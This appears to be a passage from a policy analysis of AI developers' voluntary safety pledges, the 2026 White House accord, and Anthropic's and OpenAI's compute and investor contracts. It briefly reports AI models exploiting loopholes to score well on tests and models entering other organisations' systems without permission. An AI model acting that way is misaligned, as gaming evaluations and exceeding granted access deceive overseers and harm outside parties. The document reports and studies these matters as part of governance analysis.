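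Outsiders still cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's declaration makes outside review compulsory. The rule requiring outside review applies to reports on a model that has crossed the threshold, but the declaration concerned the company's general pace. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold.

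Amodei announced the six-week pause 20 days after the declaration. The policy required a delay only if Anthropic had a clear lead or all its relevant competitors were demonstrably safe, but he could choose to delay without a binding promise. If the safety work is unfinished in January, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer will decide under the policy whether to continue the pause. They will need the board's and the trust's approval only if their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks competitors are already taking.

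## Promises made to governments, and how well they were kept

Anthropic made its promise to pause to the public, so nobody had special standing to object when the company withdrew it. A promise to a government looks stronger, because officials can follow it up and the government can respond to a breach by passing a law. AI companies have made three rounds of such promises: to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again on 29 September 2026. None carried a legal penalty, so a company that broke one risked mainly its reputation. The three rounds are therefore a fair test of how much that risk changes behaviour.

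### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They all said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

Soon afterwards, Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had promised red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, without saying how the results would affect a decision to release it. A company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept this promise.

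In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 signatories had done. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the original text, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs. They used only material the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only if it showed that the company had done what the phrase described. They agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest.

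The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
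| Share information about dangers | 53% |
| Red-team models inside and outside the company | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The score for labelling overstates how well the industry did, because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and got most of these points automatically. The other half still averaged about 84%, higher than the score for any other commitment.

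Companies were best at keeping promises that also helped them sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do, which is also a form of advertising. Only seven documented any internal red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave the government information they had not made public. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of agents with several tasks would suggest this pattern, since customers reward a published list of abilities and rarely ask about red-teaming or what companies share with the government.

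Companies scored lowest on the promise to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 23% in their results and 17% in their summary, apparently because they scored the software company Palantir at 100% in one place and zero in another. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security but not disclosed it, since a detailed description could help a thief.

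A high score doesn't guarantee good security either. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 67% on this commitment, among the better results. According to Lianhe Zaobao's Chinese-language article *英媒：Anthropic和OpenAI系统易受中国国家级黑客攻击*, the *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people, reported in December 2026 that both companies were at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels and remained highly vulnerable to state-backed hackers.

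The study's main limit, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that they scored what companies disclosed, although the companies had promised disclosure only in the commitment on public reporting. The scorers were also generous. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

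Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score partly reflects how easy it was for a company to sign, and is only weak evidence that signing changed its behavior.

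The White House set up no procedure for monitoring the companies or reporting their progress to the public. Nobody cancelled the commitments when a new administration took office in January 2025, but it had little reason to spend effort on promises its predecessor had obtained.

### Seoul and the deadline in Paris

The commitments made in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check, because anyone could see whether a company had published what it promised by the deadline. Sixteen companies signed at the summit, including Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below it.

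About ten of the 16 companies published their frameworks in time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already done so before the Seoul summit. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford reported from Paris that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had all just published theirs. So many companies publishing around the same date is good evidence that the deadline mattered, and probably the best evidence from any of the three rounds that reputation alone can get a company to act.

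The count depends on how one treats xAI, which met the deadline with a draft. It said it would publish a revised version within three months, but missed that date in May 2025 and published it in August. Seventeen months after the original deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, each publish a full safety framework.

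No government penalised any of the late companies. When the White House chose signatories for its next set of promises, xAI was among them.

Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it. xAI published its framework a few months after the Seoul deadline. By July 2026 the framework included thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so xAI had hardly begun to fulfil the purpose of its promise.

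A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a company can contest even a fairly clear breach. Google made the model available to the public in March 2025 and first published safety information about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the transparency promises it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. It had earlier explained the missing safety report by calling the March version experimental.

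Google and its critics agreed on the dates but disagreed about whether an "experimental" model that the public can use counts as released, and the Seoul text did not settle the question. Schelling would have recognised this as the kind of excuse that vague wording allows. The critics had a good case, since a safety report is most useful before people start using the model, but Google faced no visible consequences beyond some bad publicity.

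### The ratings in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the most extensive comparison of developers. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

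The experts also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges similar to Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause. Some of the four companies cited their competitors as a reason. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had anything durable to replace it with.

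These grades deserve some caution because companies gain marks for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A developer can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the people who run the index. Mistral told AFP that the method does not suit its approach to building models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anyone can download and modify Mistral's open models, which makes some of the usual controls impossible. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why the company had no safety framework to show.

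The companies' ranking is more reliable than their letter grades. Wang and colleagues studied an earlier period with a different method and also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top.

Other raters test the models instead of assessing the developers' promises. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 tests. One measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Customers can use such results to blame a specific company for a specific fault, which they can't do with a general pledge.

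But Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. In its favour, an Nvidia model did worst at resisting hidden malicious instructions, even though Gray Swan developed some of its new tests with Nvidia. Even so, the next round of promises relies heavily on people with the skill to judge these systems, who are few, and many of them have some tie to a company they might have to judge.

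### The accord of September 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish the framework for these reviews, and that only participating companies would know the details. Outsiders would then be unable to judge whether a company had followed the framework.

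The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is public. Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. The accord followed admissions by three of these companies. Infosecurity Magazine lists four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission, as well as testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI.

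*Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) describes the accord as an attempt to address public concern while avoiding new government rules. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and more than seven in ten voters had told pollsters they preferred candidates who favoured stricter guardrails. Both sides therefore gained something from the signing itself, regardless of what followed. A government that has presented an agreement as an achievement may be reluctant to announce that a signatory has broken it.

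The accord describes four layers of control. It originally set no dates, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Layer | What each company should have | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
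| Internal checking | A team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems found | Team formed by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | An independent auditor or evaluator who tests the controls | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive all the reports and make sure that the company acts on them | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

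Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it has no other force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord contains no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it, names no auditors and does not require anyone to publish an audit. An auditor who finds something alarming reports it to a committee of the company's own directors, and the accord does not specify what the committee must then do. This may well help directors, who at OpenAI once struggled to find out what was happening in their own company, but it does little for anyone outside the company.

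The accord also leaves open what makes an auditor independent. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and decides what the audit covers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an auditor could test controls it had helped to design, and that customers could mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for a general endorsement. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the National Law Review makes much the same criticism.

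Choosing auditors may also be politically awkward. Eastland reports that administration officials distrusted the groups best qualified to test frontier models, because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters tend to favour slowing AI down. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". A developer that wants to stay on good terms with the White House might prefer an ordinary accounting or cybersecurity firm, which would know much about controls but perhaps far less about how a model might evade them.

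So far the signatories of the AI Responsibility Accord have mostly set dates. The White House created a task force in October, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The White House statement on the December meeting, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), promises action by every signatory but attaches no consequence to missing a date.

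The accord's promises require little new from some companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already committed to outside evaluation, and both have a board committee concerned with safety. Companies that start further behind will be a better test. In July the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and advised Meta to set up a way to audit its safety framework. If both companies have a working safety team and a credible auditor in the new year, the accord will probably be part of the reason.

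### What happened in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried this. In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere, including those with good safety records. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required every member to accept principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Members reported on their own progress. In the programme's first decade, the association neither required outside checks nor expelled anyone for falling short.

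Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law requires factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, so King and Lenox could compare members with other chemical companies without relying on the programme's own figures. They followed the companies from 1987 to 1996 and adjusted for each plant's size, its line of business and the toxicity of its releases.

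Large companies, well-known companies and companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. After joining, they improved no faster than companies outside it, and by some measures more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that, unless such a programme can punish its members, it attracts companies that want the good name without the effort.

The comparison is limited because toxic releases are only one part of safety, and the programme may have pushed non-members to improve too, which would hide some of its effect. But AI developers are in a similar position to the chemical companies after Bhopal. An attack by one company's agents makes people nervous about every developer, so each has a reason to sign a common pledge and leave the expensive work to the others. The chemical industry was easier to study because companies had to report their pollution. Without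 those reports, King and Lenox would have had only the companies' own accounts of their progress, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues had.

### When reputation works

Across all these cases, reputation had the most effect when a breach would have been specific, visible and easy to pin on one company. The Seoul deadline met all three conditions because each company had promised one document by one date, and only that company could be blamed if it was missing.

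Most of the other promises fail at least one condition. "Protecting children" is too vague for anyone to tell when a company has broken the promise. The promise to protect model weights is specific enough, but outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping it until someone steals the weights. The signatories of the 2026 accord also agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards. If no standards emerge, each can blame the other five.

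A vaguely worded promise protects a company much as secrecy does. If only a tenth of its customers, staff and regulators would agree that it had broken its word, it risks only about a tenth of the damage it would suffer from an obvious breach.

Clear breaches can still go unpunished if the people who notice them don't mind. After employee protests in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts that Google formally dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation. The change was specific and public, and Google alone was responsible for it, but defence ministries had little reason to punish a supplier for becoming willing to work with them. A reputation for caution helps a developer most when its customers and regulators want caution, and in 2026 the White House has also wanted speed.

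### Promises as a standard for courts and legislators

Defenders of voluntary promises reply that immediate compliance is the wrong measure. According to Wildeford, a promise can gain legal force later, without the company's consent. American courts judge negligence by whether a company took reasonable care, and they consider what similar companies do and what experts in the field think is necessary. Once most developers test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons, a developer that skips the test will find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

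Legislators can also turn voluntary promises into law. Wildeford points to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations before the federal government made many of them rules. Trying a practice voluntarily first shows whether it is workable, which is useful when a badly designed law could do harm for decades. The signatories of the 2026 accord accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". California and the European Union have already done this with safety frameworks, which are now compulsory for the largest developers.

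The best argument for the three rounds of promises, especially the Seoul commitments, is that they make it easier to require safety frameworks by law. Once a dozen companies have written such frameworks, they can hardly call the requirement impossible.

The argument works less well if the promises get weaker over time. If courts judge a developer partly by its competitors' conduct, four leading companies that all drop their pledges to pause also make it easier to defend a company that doesn't pause. Courts need not accept a low standard just because a whole industry shares it. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for failing to carry radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs had them. But an injured person has a harder case when nobody in the industry does better.

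The speed of AI development is also a problem. Aviation had decades to turn habits into law, and others could learn from its accidents, terrible as they were. Wildeford, who supports voluntary commitments as a first step, doubts that AI allows for so much trial and error. Companies can also cite a voluntary agreement as a reason not to pass a law. Ee and O'Brien noted in 2023 that the first commitments might either lead to regulation or hinder it.

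Precise wording strengthens legal pressure on developers for the same reason that it strengthens reputational pressure. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal, the evidence that would prove a company had met it, and which kinds of company it applies to. The dates agreed in December 2026 go some way towards this. If a model causes serious damage next spring and its developer is the only signatory that never hired an auditor, the victims' lawyers can tell a jury that every other signatory did.

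## Contracts with investors and computing suppliers

Contracts with investors and computing suppliers are the most enforceable promises that frontier developers have made, although most are promises to pay money. If OpenAI missed a payment to Microsoft, Microsoft would know within days and could sue. In the hostage formula, pH ≥ G, this means that p, the chance that somebody detects and punishes the breach, is close to 1. Nobody watches a published safety policy as closely or has as much to gain from enforcing it.

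### Microsoft and the arrival of AGI

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion (Edwards 2025, *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*). Microsoft then supplied billions of dollars' worth of computing through its cloud service, Azure, in return for a licence to OpenAI's technology and a share of its revenue. OpenAI could not have trained its models without computing on that scale, and Microsoft built the models into its own products. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, OpenAI's accounts show that about 81% of its cost of revenue, roughly what it spends on serving customers, went to Microsoft.

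One clause excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence and let OpenAI's board alone decide when the company had reached it. The clause was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the control of the charity rather than a company with ordinary shareholders. AGI seemed remote in 2019, so Microsoft could accept the clause without expecting to lose much.

As AGI came to seem closer, OpenAI could use the clause as a threat. By declaring AGI, the board could cut Microsoft off from the technology it had paid for and release OpenAI from its exclusive arrangements. The threat was useful even if the board never carried it out, and the definition of AGI was loose enough to make it believable. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI had considered declaring AGI early on the basis of an AI coding agent. These claims are unproven, but Microsoft had to allow for the possibility. OpenAI wanted Microsoft's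 support for its restructuring and more freedom to buy computing elsewhere, and in exchange it could offer to give up its right to exclude Microsoft from AGI.

### Two new agreements in six months

Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to new terms in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft received a 27% stake worth about $135 billion and kept its access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI. An independent expert panel, instead of OpenAI's board, would verify that AGI had been achieved. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing orders.

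This ended Microsoft's exclusivity only over the computing OpenAI bought, although Fortune describes it as the end of Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights. Microsoft kept the exclusive right to offer access to OpenAI's models through its cloud until the panel verified AGI, with exceptions such as US national security customers.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly stated that the definition of AGI and the procedure for recognising it had not changed. Two months later they dropped both. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracked the wording on his blog, notes that under the April agreement, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also concludes that the AGI clause is gone.

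| | Early terms | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived? | OpenAI's board | Independent panel | The contract no longer depends on it |
| Does Microsoft get the models after AGI? | No | Yes, through 2032 | Yes, through 2032 |
| Where can OpenAI sell access to its models? | Mainly Azure | Mainly Azure, until AGI | Any cloud |
| What share of revenue does OpenAI pay Microsoft? | 20% | 20%, until AGI | 20%, through 2030, up to a cap |

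The clause had stopped protecting OpenAI's mission before April. Under the October terms, a finding of AGI would have ended the revenue share, Microsoft's exclusivity and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, but Microsoft would have kept the models. The panel was there to settle a commercial question between the two companies, and by April they had found a simpler way to settle it.

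Amazon helped bring about the second agreement. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not sue. The second agreement let OpenAI sell through Amazon and gave Microsoft payments that would continue even if AGI were declared. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue.

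The bet made by Schelling's house buyer has the same weakness, because it stops binding him once everyone with a stake in it can agree to cancel it. The public had an interest in the AGI clause but was not a party to the contract. OpenAI's nonprofit might have defended the clause on the public's behalf, but nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board. The clause would have been much harder to trade away if the two companies had needed an attorney general's consent to drop it.

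There were decent reasons for dropping the AGI clause. The value of a $135 billion stake depended on a vague test, which made a lawsuit more likely. The test also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI whether or not it had built it. The clause restricted only who could use AGI and did not require OpenAI to build it carefully.

### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic has bought computing from more suppliers than OpenAI did in its early years, and has promised them far more money. At the end of 2025 it had $54.6 billion of computing commitments that it could not cancel, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). By 2 November 2026 its total commitments, nearly all for computing, had reached $895.4 billion. Eight days later Anthropic put the total at $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing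 Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

Anthropic signs contracts so far ahead because it expects a chip shortage to limit AI development and must order capacity 12 to 18 months before using it. Some of the main contracts bind the company much more firmly than others. The table draws on Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) and, for the latest changes, TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*.

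| Supplier | Commitment | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in equipment leases | Only if one side defaults |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to 2033 | Only for a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Up to $120.5 billion, to 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | $110 billion, to 2036 | Only for a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion, to 2033 | Only for a serious breach by Microsoft |
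| Lambda | $41.3 billion, to 2034 | Either side may cancel $34.9 billion of it |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their computing capacity. The company told investors, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference" (quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*).

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, which leaves roughly $680 billion that looks firm. The total excludes payments without a fixed amount, which Anthropic estimates at another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to The National Law Review.

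Firm contracts also bind suppliers. A partner that can withdraw at any time can object to a developer's conduct by threatening to leave, but Broadcom can no longer do this unless Anthropic defaults. Anthropic has gained a secure supply of chips and Broadcom a secure income, and in exchange both have given up much of the leverage that interdependence might have provided.

SpaceXAI kept more leverage because it can also cancel on 90 days' notice. Its owner, Elon Musk, wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's AI was "misanthropic and evil", but in May he agreed to rent Anthropic a data centre. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, an unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. Musk could therefore cut off much of a rival's computing, but SpaceX would lose about a third of its revenue unless he found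 another tenant.

### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's costs are largely fixed, but Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time, so its margins would shrink if demand slowed.

Losing a single customer would affect Anthropic less than it would have in 2025, when two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, its five largest customers together provided about 25%, and none provided more than 10%, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*.

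But Anthropic has become more dependent on the cloud companies that sell access to Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft customers can buy it through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters calculated that the fee came to about 16 cents per dollar of sales in 2025.

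The three cloud companies own part of Anthropic, supply its computing, bring in almost half its sales and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these companies can see its prices and might favour their own models. They would be well placed to demand safer conduct, but also to demand lower prices or better access, which are easier to explain to their own shareholders.

Many customers would find it hard to leave quickly, even if their contracts allowed it. ITPro cites a survey of 500 American executives in which 47% said their businesses would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. Because these customers depend on reliable service, they may oppose reckless testing, but they may also oppose any pause that interrupts their work.

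### What a six-month pause would leave owing

The contract with SpaceXAI shows how a fixed bill bears on the decision to pause. Once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the fee is about $3.1 billion a month. If Anthropic left those chips idle for six months, it would still owe

6 × $3.1 billion = $18.6 billion.

The termination rights can reduce this amount, depending on when the pause starts. Anthropic rents the capacity under more than one agreement, with lock-in periods that end in January and March 2027. Once an agreement's lock-in period ends, either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic paused in January, it might still owe most of the $18.6 billion, depending on how the fee is divided between the agreements. If it paused in April or later, it could give notice on the first day and owe about three months' fees, or $9.3 billion.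 But it would lose the chips and might struggle to replace them when it wanted to resume.

During a short pause, Anthropic would probably keep the contract and continue paying. At the full rate, its fees to SpaceXAI over the six-week delay that Amodei announced in November would be about $4.3 billion.

Anthropic owes this money whether or not it pauses, so the cost of pausing is what the chips would otherwise have earned. The fixed bill affects the decision only if pausing would leave the company unable to pay, or if its managers feel they must justify idle chips. Managers often feel this way even when the money can't be recovered.

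### Do the contracts push Anthropic to hurry?

Some of the terms reward growth. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can cover certain lease payments to Broadcom by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the increase would add about $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could also convert the notes at 85% of the market price, so that every $85 of debt would buy $100 of shares. The deal in effect penalizes Anthropic if it grows too slowly, but Anthropic attached no such penalty to its promise to pause for safety.

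The bills will also rise, from about $70 billion in the year to September 2027 to an average of about $116 billion a year over the following three and a quarter years if nothing is cancelled. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, and it must also pay staff and cloud partners from that. It therefore needs to keep growing quickly. According to thezvi, it told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to speed up its own AI research.

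Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Before setting its final share price, it expected another $84.6 billion from its listing and a private sale of shares. Even with no revenue, the combined sum would cover its scheduled computing payments for a little over two years if none of it went to wages or other expenses. The contracts would therefore probably not force Anthropic to abandon a pause of a few months.

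A pause in training also need not leave chips idle. Anthropic runs its computing as a single pool, so it could move chips from training to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers used at most 27% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, and in the third quarter it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing to meet demand. With chips freed by a pause, it could buy less short-term computing. It could also use some of those chips for safety research, which earns nothing immediately but may shorten the pause.

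Anthropic has delayed training despite these contracts. Before the pause in November, it put off the first stage of training a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic disclosed this delay in its October filing and warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors.

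The pressure described in that warning is the stronger one. Moving chips to customers helps only while customers still want the existing models. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, and thezvi attributes the weak quarter partly to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's. Other factors also affected sales, but a company that stopped training for a year while its rivals continued could expect a much larger loss. The contracts add to this pressure because they require Anthropic to keep its revenue high for years. They would make a delay of several years very difficult, though they have little effect on a delay of weeks.

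Suppliers could write less harmful contracts, for example by letting developers postpone payments while a regulator or outside evaluator kept a model on hold. This would probably raise the price, since the supplier would still have to pay for its buildings and chips.

### Investors who fear a disaster

Investors also have reason to want caution. Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion of Anthropic's stock, which a serious accident could make nearly worthless. Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" while concerns about AI safety were so prominent, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). This suggests that fear of an accident can delay access to capital, although worries about an AI bubble may also have influenced the decision.

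However, shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a release might cause $5 trillion of damage, investors in a $1 trillion company have a financial reason to worry about at most $1 trillion of it. The worst outcomes may not affect their choices at all because, as thezvi remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

A fund that owns shares in every large AI company has somewhat different interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicts that most institutional investors will hold close to the whole sector. Such a fund gains little when Anthropic takes a customer from Microsoft, and it loses money if an accident at either company damages both. It should therefore be more willing than a single company's founder to accept an industry-wide slowdown, if the growth it gave up was worth less than the risk it avoided. There is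 little sign that funds have pressed for such a slowdown, and few investment managers even asked about governance before Anthropic's listing.

### Suppliers who invest in their customers

In November 2025 Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, much of which would run on Nvidia's chips. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reported the announcement amid concern about an AI bubble. Critics call such deals circular because some of the suppliers' money returns to them as sales.

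The arrangement has an ordinary commercial purpose. A young company needs equipment before it has the revenue to pay for it, and a supplier that expects the company to succeed may be willing to help finance the purchase. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add $15 billion, but Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon $110 billion, so most of that money has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors rather than from Amazon.

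A single event can hurt a supplier in several ways. If demand for Claude collapsed, Amazon would lose a large computing customer and its fees on Claude's sales, and its stake in Anthropic would fall in value. The effect on its accounts could be considerable, since Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock.

Broadcom has guaranteed part of a customer's debt. In a $63 billion deal announced in October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the new company can sell the equipment, and Broadcom pays any shortfall between the sale price and 72.5% of the amount outstanding. For example, if Anthropic still owed $40 billion, the guaranteed amount would be $29 billion. If the equipment then sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay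 $14 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion.

The guarantee makes the loan safer for each bank, but Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School told Fortune, in comments summarised by UA.News, that such guarantees may concentrate risk in the wider financial system. A crisis at Anthropic would probably coincide with weak demand for AI chips generally, so the equipment would be worth least when the lenders needed to sell it. These chips also suit fewer users than Nvidia's.

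### When a developer becomes too costly to restrain

The Bank of England has warned in its financial stability reports that AI companies' share prices look stretched. It has also said that the industry increasingly borrows to build data centres, so a sharp fall in those prices could cause losses for lenders as well as shareholders.

The Bank was concerned with financial stability, but the same exposure could weaken safety regulation. Suppose a government finds that a developer has taken unacceptable risks and considers halting its training for a year. A halt might cause the developer to miss payments to its suppliers, whose shares make up a large part of many pension funds. Officials who would have stopped a small company may settle for a fine, or even help the developer raise money. If the developer's managers expect this, the threat of a halt will deter them less.

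A government can announce that it will let a reckless developer fail, but the announcement is hard to believe once enough people's savings depend on that developer. Kydland and Prescott describe the same problem with a flood plain, where a government says it won't protect new houses but people expect it to build flood defences once the houses are there.

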